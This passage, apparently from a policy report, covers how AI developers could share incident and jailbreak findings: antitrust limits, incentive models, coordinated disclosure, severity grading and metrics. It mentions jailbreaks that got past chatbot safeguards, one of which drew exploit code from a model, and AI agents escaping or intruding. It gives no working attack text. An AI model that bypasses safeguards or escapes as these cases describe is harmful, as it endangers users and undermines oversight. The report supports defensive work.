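If the companies did agree to slow down, safety would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was unsafe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

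In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert cites that case as a reason not to let agencies trade off competition against safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked its panel in November whether an agreement to slow down or coordinate the rollout of AI should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that official guidance would help. One expert preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber quotes seven anonymous answers and gives no total, so this is more a collection of informed opinions than a survey.

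None of the seven was answering a question about incident reports. A developer that learns how a rival's agent escaped can still release what it likes when it likes, so sharing that information restricts nobody. After a serious incident, however, sharing information could become mixed up with agreeing to halt work. In July 2026 Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on its own. If it had agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would halt theirs until further notice, its lawyers would have faced a much harder antitrust question. The safest practice is to share the facts and let each company decide alone how to respond.

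### Two economic models of sharing

Even when sharing is clearly legal, a company may prefer to receive reports and send none. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses this incentive for companies defending against hackers. In its model, two companies each spend money on security and can share some of what they learn with each other.

As a simplified example, suppose two developers, A and B, would each spend $12 million a year on red-teaming if they worked alone, and half the value of each one's work carries over to the other when they share. If both share, each can spend $8 million and be as well protected as before, because it gets another $4 million worth of protection from its rival. Now suppose A stops sending its findings but still receives B's. B has to go back to spending $12 million, which gives A $6 million worth of protection,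 so A can cut its own spending to $6 million. By withholding its findings, A saves another $2 million a year, while B spends $4 million more.

Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing can give companies the same security for less money, but that without some incentive each company will try to free-ride on the others, and the industry will spend too little on security. Their model also suggests that developers who cut their testing budgets after joining a scheme may be saving money without becoming any safer, so the scheme's success could be misread.

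*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices to the model. In it, better security attracts customers, and a company that shares more also has reason to invest more in security. Sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies benefit more. Fierce competition between AI developers could therefore be a reason to share. However, part of the benefit in the model comes from weaker price competition, which antitrust enforcers are supposed to prevent.

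Sharing replaces spending in one model and encourages it in the other, and neither model measures what real companies did. In both, companies left to themselves may share less than would be best for all of them.

### Why two companies may both stay silent

Suppose companies A and B each know of a failure that the other has not noticed. Learning about the other's failure is worth $6 million to each company. Describing its own failure costs each company $2 million in legal risk, staff time and bad press. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

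| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 2, B gains 6 |
| A stays silent | A gains 6, B loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is $2 million better off staying silent. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and each misses out on $4 million.

A scheme can change the outcome by changing the payoffs. The next table shows what A gets under various arrangements if B shares.

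| Arrangement | A shares | A stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 4 | 6 |
| Only companies that contribute receive reports | 4 | 0 |
| Insurer takes $3 million off the premiums of companies that share | 7 | 6 |
| $10 million fine for silence, with a 25% chance of detection | 4 | 3.5 |

The membership rule makes the biggest difference and costs almost nothing, which helps explain why the banks in ORX adopted it. But it gives A no reason to go first, because A still loses $2 million if B stays silent. An organiser can solve this by collecting commitments and starting only when enough companies have signed. The rule also doesn't stop members from sending empty reports.

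Insurance could encourage companies to report failures, as it does for American nuclear plants, because the insurer pays for the next accident and wants to prevent it. An insurer could also discourage reporting by raising the premium of any company that admits to a failure, so a discount for reporting has to outweigh the expected increase.

The fine's effect depends on how likely A is to be caught. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is only $1 million, and A goes back to staying silent. A legal duty to report near misses would therefore need log inspections or a very large fine to be effective.

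Reciprocity can replace formal rules if the same companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each shares until it catches the other keeping quiet, and then stops for good. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, A does better by sharing as long as:

4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6

The left side is what A can expect from sharing in every round, and the right side is what it gets by staying silent once. The condition holds if δ is at least one third, and developers that expect to be in business next year easily meet that threshold. But if B takes four rounds to notice A's silence, A collects $6 million four times before B stops sharing, so δ has to be at least 76%. In practice, B may never notice, because it can't tell whether A hid an incident, failed to detect one or had none.

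In all these figures, B's accident has no effect on A. Suppose instead that the accident would send B's customers to A, so that A gives up $5 million in new business by preventing it. If the same is true for B, each loses $1 million even when both share, and the membership rule no longer helps. But if B's accident would frighten customers away from AI altogether, A might gain $3 million by preventing it, and would then share even if B never did.

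American nuclear operators were in the second situation after Three Mile Island. AI developers may be moving towards it, since Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Google's long silence about Gemini's intrusions suggests that some developers have not yet reached it.

### What investors and customers do

A listed company also has to think about its share price. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but that later came out. Share prices fell by about 0.7% when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when somebody else revealed one it had withheld. The researchers estimated that managers tend to disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance it has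 happened.

Companies withheld the more serious attacks, so their shares would probably have fallen further even if they had disclosed them. The fivefold difference therefore does not measure the effect of silence alone. The figures also come from attacks by outsiders, and investors might judge a company more harshly if its own agent attacked somebody. Still, 0.7% of a company worth $1 trillion is $7 billion, far more than the legal costs of most incidents. For such a company, even a small chance that a report lowers the share price could matter more than a waived fine.

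Confidential reporting reduces this cost, since investors can't react to a report they never see. But the developer that wrote the report could still lose customers if rivals learn its identity. A salesperson at a competing developer could mention the failure to a bank that is choosing between the two companies. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses doesn't include this, but a private remark to a customer is hard to trace.

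### Schemes that keep rivals out

The more useful a scheme is, the more it hurts a company to be left out. Suppose five large developers warn each other about a new jailbreak, and a start-up hears about it only after criminals have used it. The start-up's product looks less safe, and the company may lose customers for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its work. If regulators or insurers also treat membership as a sign of good practice, the start-up is at a further disadvantage.

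The US Supreme Court considered this kind of exclusion in a 1945 case about the Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers own jointly. It held that the agency had broken the Sherman Act with rules that helped members keep their local competitors out. Later decisions give associations more freedom to choose their members, as long as they don't control something that companies need in order to compete.

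Companies can also use safety rules against competitors. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that this had unreasonably restrained trade, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. One of the Chamber's experts warns that standards have a long history of being used this way, and Ferguson's suspicion of barriers that protect established companies comes from the same worry.

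a16z (2026), an investment firm that backs many start-ups, has proposed that the agencies judge collaborations by market share and concentration, with thresholds that start-ups fall well below. That would leave small companies free to cooperate and subject the largest developers to closer scrutiny. The firm would profit from such a rule, but the rule makes sense anyway, because an exchange between start-ups can hardly move the market.

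Large developers can reasonably defend excluding some companies from a sharing scheme. A working jailbreak becomes more dangerous with every company that holds it, and a new member might have poor security or leak what it learns. A scheme can address these risks by publishing its security requirements, admitting any company that meets them and letting someone outside the membership hear appeals. The Frontier Model Forum's planned trial with non-members will test whether its exchange can work more widely.

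The rule that only contributors receive reports stops large companies from receiving reports without sharing their own, but it may also exclude small developers that have had no incidents worth reporting. A scheme could count regular log reviews as a contribution, so that a company with nothing to report can still take part. It should also send urgent warnings to every developer at risk, including non-members, because an agent that exploits a flaw at a non-member can damage other companies too.

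## Turning shared findings into fixes and measuring the effect

Even a warning that reaches every developer helps only if somebody fixes the flaw and checks that the fix works. Software companies use a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the affected companies privately, and they have a limited time to fix the flaw before the details become public. AI developers have begun to adopt this process, though parts of it suit AI models poorly.

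### One flaw in many chatbots

By March 2025, two researchers had each found a jailbreak that worked on most of the leading chatbots with little change in wording. They reported the jailbreaks to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected products for the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven for the second.

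The centre notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which makes Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The note gives no reason for the difference.

The note includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which considered the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The centre recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, but also named it among the affected products. It listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected too, but the note gives no date on which anyone notified Microsoft. The centre wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. It did not name the vendors or publish a retest, so outsiders can't tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

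### A report that other developers can use

The March 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass it on. As Longpre and Appel describe it, each report would contain:

- the system and the time of the failure
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
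- for harmful outputs, a measure of how often they appear

The centre would route each report to everyone who could help fix the problem, including data suppliers and the developers of affected systems. Tags could automate much of this. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta subscribes to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

The closest thing to such a centre so far is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

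People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first say whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept reports of such material and directs people to the authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other reports need only six answers, though people can fill in up to 30 fields to give more detail. They can then download the report or choose which developers, agencies and databases should get it.

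By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, so there is no central store for an attacker to steal, but nobody can use the system to count reports or follow them up. Somebody else has to check each flaw and find out who is affected. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's existing system. Specialists there review the reports, look for other affected products and arrange disclosure where they think it necessary. They can also issue a CVE number, a public serial number for a known flaw.

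*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a tool for reporting AI flaws that delivered reports to only a few organisations when it came out on 1 July 2026. The tool's designers have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

The US government has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but it handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. For jailbreaks, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that two federal agencies reproduce each reported attack, test it on models across the industry, grade its severity and authorise publication. Testing across the industry would fill the largest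 gap in FLARE-AI, which depends on the reporter or the recipient to work out whose models are vulnerable.

Contracts can also stop researchers from warning other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical or biological weapons, but the researchers must sign non-disclosure agreements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that these agreements don't clearly let a researcher tell another developer that the same attack works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

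Both men test AI models themselves and would benefit from easier terms. But Anthropic has already shown that such terms can work. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected developers what they find.

### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

A programmer can usually confirm a software bug by repeating the steps in the report. Attacks on language models are harder to confirm because the models' output is partly random, so the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. If an attack works 5% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of it failing every time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and may wrongly close the case. If the report gives the success rate, the developer can work out how many attempts to make.

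Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know which version of the model the reporter used and whether the reporter reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms in the survey ask only for the model's name.

After reproducing the flaw, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could obtain it.

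Anthropic illustrates the first of these with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Severity can also differ between developers. A jailbreak that gets nothing useful out of a weak model may be dangerous on a stronger one, so each developer should grade it on its own models.

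### What counts as a fix

A software company can usually fix a flaw by correcting the faulty code and sending out an update. An AI developer may instead retrain part of the model on examples of the attack, change the model's instructions, or add a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers). Any of these can fix the flaw only partly or make the product worse at something else.

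Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way around its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The restrictions ended on 30 June.

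When Anthropic tested rival models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. This suggests the jailbreak had not unlocked any unusual ability. The security expert Alex Stamos also thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But the tests don't show whether Amazon's technique would get past other companies' safeguards. A shared scheme could have answered that question by asking each developer to try the technique on its own products.

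Developers and outside testers disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google says this takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws. The draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if nobody can fix it soon, which seems better than leaving it out of the disclosure process.

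Open-weight models are even harder to fix. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once. A developer that has released the weights can publish a corrected version, and companies that host the model can add filters, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. A notice that a flaw has been fixed should therefore list the versions the fix covers.

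Somebody other than the engineers who made the repair should then retest it. They should try the original attack and reworded versions of it, along with a set of harmless requests to see whether the repair blocks those too. To be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts without a success. The developer should repeat the test on every later model, because new training can bring an old flaw back.

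### How much to publish, and when

Published details can help attackers. A software flaw usually takes some skill to exploit, but the text of a jailbreak may work as soon as somebody pastes it into a chatbot. A flaw that is kept secret is still dangerous, because others may discover it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company's work on critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. One security company had found a flaw with the help of an OpenAI model, and another had discovered it independently.

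Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the people who maintain PHP decided who would learn of the flaws first. Security companies such as Cloudflare then prepared protections before the details became public. AI developers could do the same by giving companies that host their models a filter to install before a flaw's details are published.

Disclosure periods for software flaws are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would cut its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, because AI is getting better at finding them. A month may be too short to retrain a model, though it was enough for the Fable 5 classifier. A scheme could set one deadline for interim protection, such as a filter, and a later one for a full repair.

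Delaying publication of a flaw protects people only if somebody can use the time to fix it. The testing organisation Transluce builds this principle into its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce gives developers advance private notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly as flaws with a specific and feasible technical fix. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category.

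A scheme can release different details to different people instead of keeping everything secret or publishing it all. Security teams often do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The right-hand column shows how a scheme might use the labels for a jailbreak.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
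|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A working attack that nobody can yet block |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The attack's text, for staff who test and repair models |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it | A filter for business customers to install |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | The type of attack and its warning signs |
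| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The lesson, affected versions and retest results |

One report can contain parts with different labels. The sender chooses the labels, and a recipient must ask before sharing more widely. A label that is too strict can delay a repair, since an engineer who receives an attack under TLP:RED can't pass it to the colleague who runs the tests. TLP:AMBER may be too loose for a developer with thousands of business clients. The labels have no legal force of their own and don't restrict how recipients use the information, so a scheme would still need an agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's, which lists permitted uses.

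### What a rising number of reports means

The number of reports a scheme receives depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

Suppose AI companies have 200 incidents in a scheme's first year. Their staff notice half of them and report a fifth of those, which makes 20 reports. The next year there are 150 incidents, but staff notice 80% of them and report half of those, which makes 60 reports. The number of reports has tripled even though incidents have fallen by a quarter.

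Counts of software vulnerabilities are similarly hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* gives a forecast of 50,000 to 70,000 new CVE numbers in 2026. A large number may mean that software contains more flaws, that more people and AI tools are looking for them, or both.

An organiser can tell these explanations apart by staging harmless incidents and counting how many get reported. If companies report 5 of 50 staged incidents in the first year, they are probably catching about 10% of real ones, so 20 reports of real incidents suggest that about 200 occurred. If they report 20 of 50 in the second year, they are probably catching about 40%, so 60 reports suggest about 150 real incidents. This works only if the staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones. Even an accurate count doesn't show that anyone has learned from the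 reports, as people in medicine found.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Organisations can compare reports from two channels to estimate how many incidents both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose a confidential scheme logs 60 incidents in a year and a public database logs 40, with 12 in common. The scheme caught 12 of the database's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, its 60 reports imply about 200 in total:

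total ≈ (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two channels logged 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 appeared in neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appeared in both. A standard 95% range for the total runs from about 120 to 265.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident's appearance in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. In practice, serious incidents tend to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 serious incidents and 400 minor ones, and each channel catches 60% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones. Each then logs 70 incidents, with about 22 in common. The formula gives 223, about half the true total of 450.

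The estimate can also be too high. If companies that use one channel don't use the other, the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance. Removing names can also reduce the overlap that staff find, because they may not recognise two accounts of one event. If they spot only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. They should therefore match reports before removing names, and count only incidents that fit the same definition and period.

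A scheme could get closer to independence by replacing one channel with an audit of randomly chosen test records, since each record would have the same chance of selection whether or not it contained a serious incident. But the estimate would still leave out any kind of incident that auditors can't recognise.

### Measures of learning

To judge whether a scheme helps, its organiser needs to follow each warning after sending it. Four measures would cover most of the process.

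| Measure | Data needed | What is public today |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to notice | When the report arrived and when each affected developer heard | CERT Coordination Center's notification dates, but not when the jailbreak reports arrived |
| Share of members that tested for a shared flaw | Who received the warning, and the date and result of each test | Apparently nothing |
| Repeat incidents of a known kind | Causes in a common format, dates and the number of test runs | Individual cases, but apparently no rate |
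| Fixes confirmed by retest | Versions, number of attempts, results and who ran the test | Results for single flaws, such as the Fable 5 jailbreak |

No AI scheme, including the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, appears to publish all four, or even one of them regularly for all its members.

The time from report to notice is the easiest to measure, and it can reveal serious delays. Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security official who now advises a security company, writes in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that the department's cyber threat information often took weeks or months to reach other federal agencies. A scheme should publish the longest delay as well as the average, because an average can hide it. In the 2025 jailbreak case, five developers heard on the same day, but X heard 33 days later.

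The share of members that tested for a flaw shows how widely members acted on the warning. Each member could reply that it had tested and found the flaw, had tested and not found it, or had not tested. The scheme could then report that, for example, five of six members had tested within two weeks, without revealing whose model was vulnerable.

The rate of repeat incidents is the closest measure of whether companies have learned. A scheme should count repeats per million test runs and separate companies that had received the warning from those that hadn't. It has to get its members to act on warnings if most repeats happen at companies that knew of the flaw, or reach more companies if most happen elsewhere.

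An average repair time can mislead because it leaves out unfixed flaws. Suppose four developers repair a flaw in 10, 12, 20 and 30 days and a fifth never does. The average for completed repairs is 18 days, but this omits the fifth developer. It would be more honest to report that four of the five fixed the flaw within 30 days and one did not, counting a repair only once it has passed a retest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks found in every model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Publishing results for each model would suit flaws that outsiders find in public products, since customers could compare developers. For incidents that companies report in confidence, a scheme should publish only combined figures. Collecting the data need not take much extra work. If SAFE distributes its planned tests as software, that software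 could also record when each member ran a test and whether its model passed.
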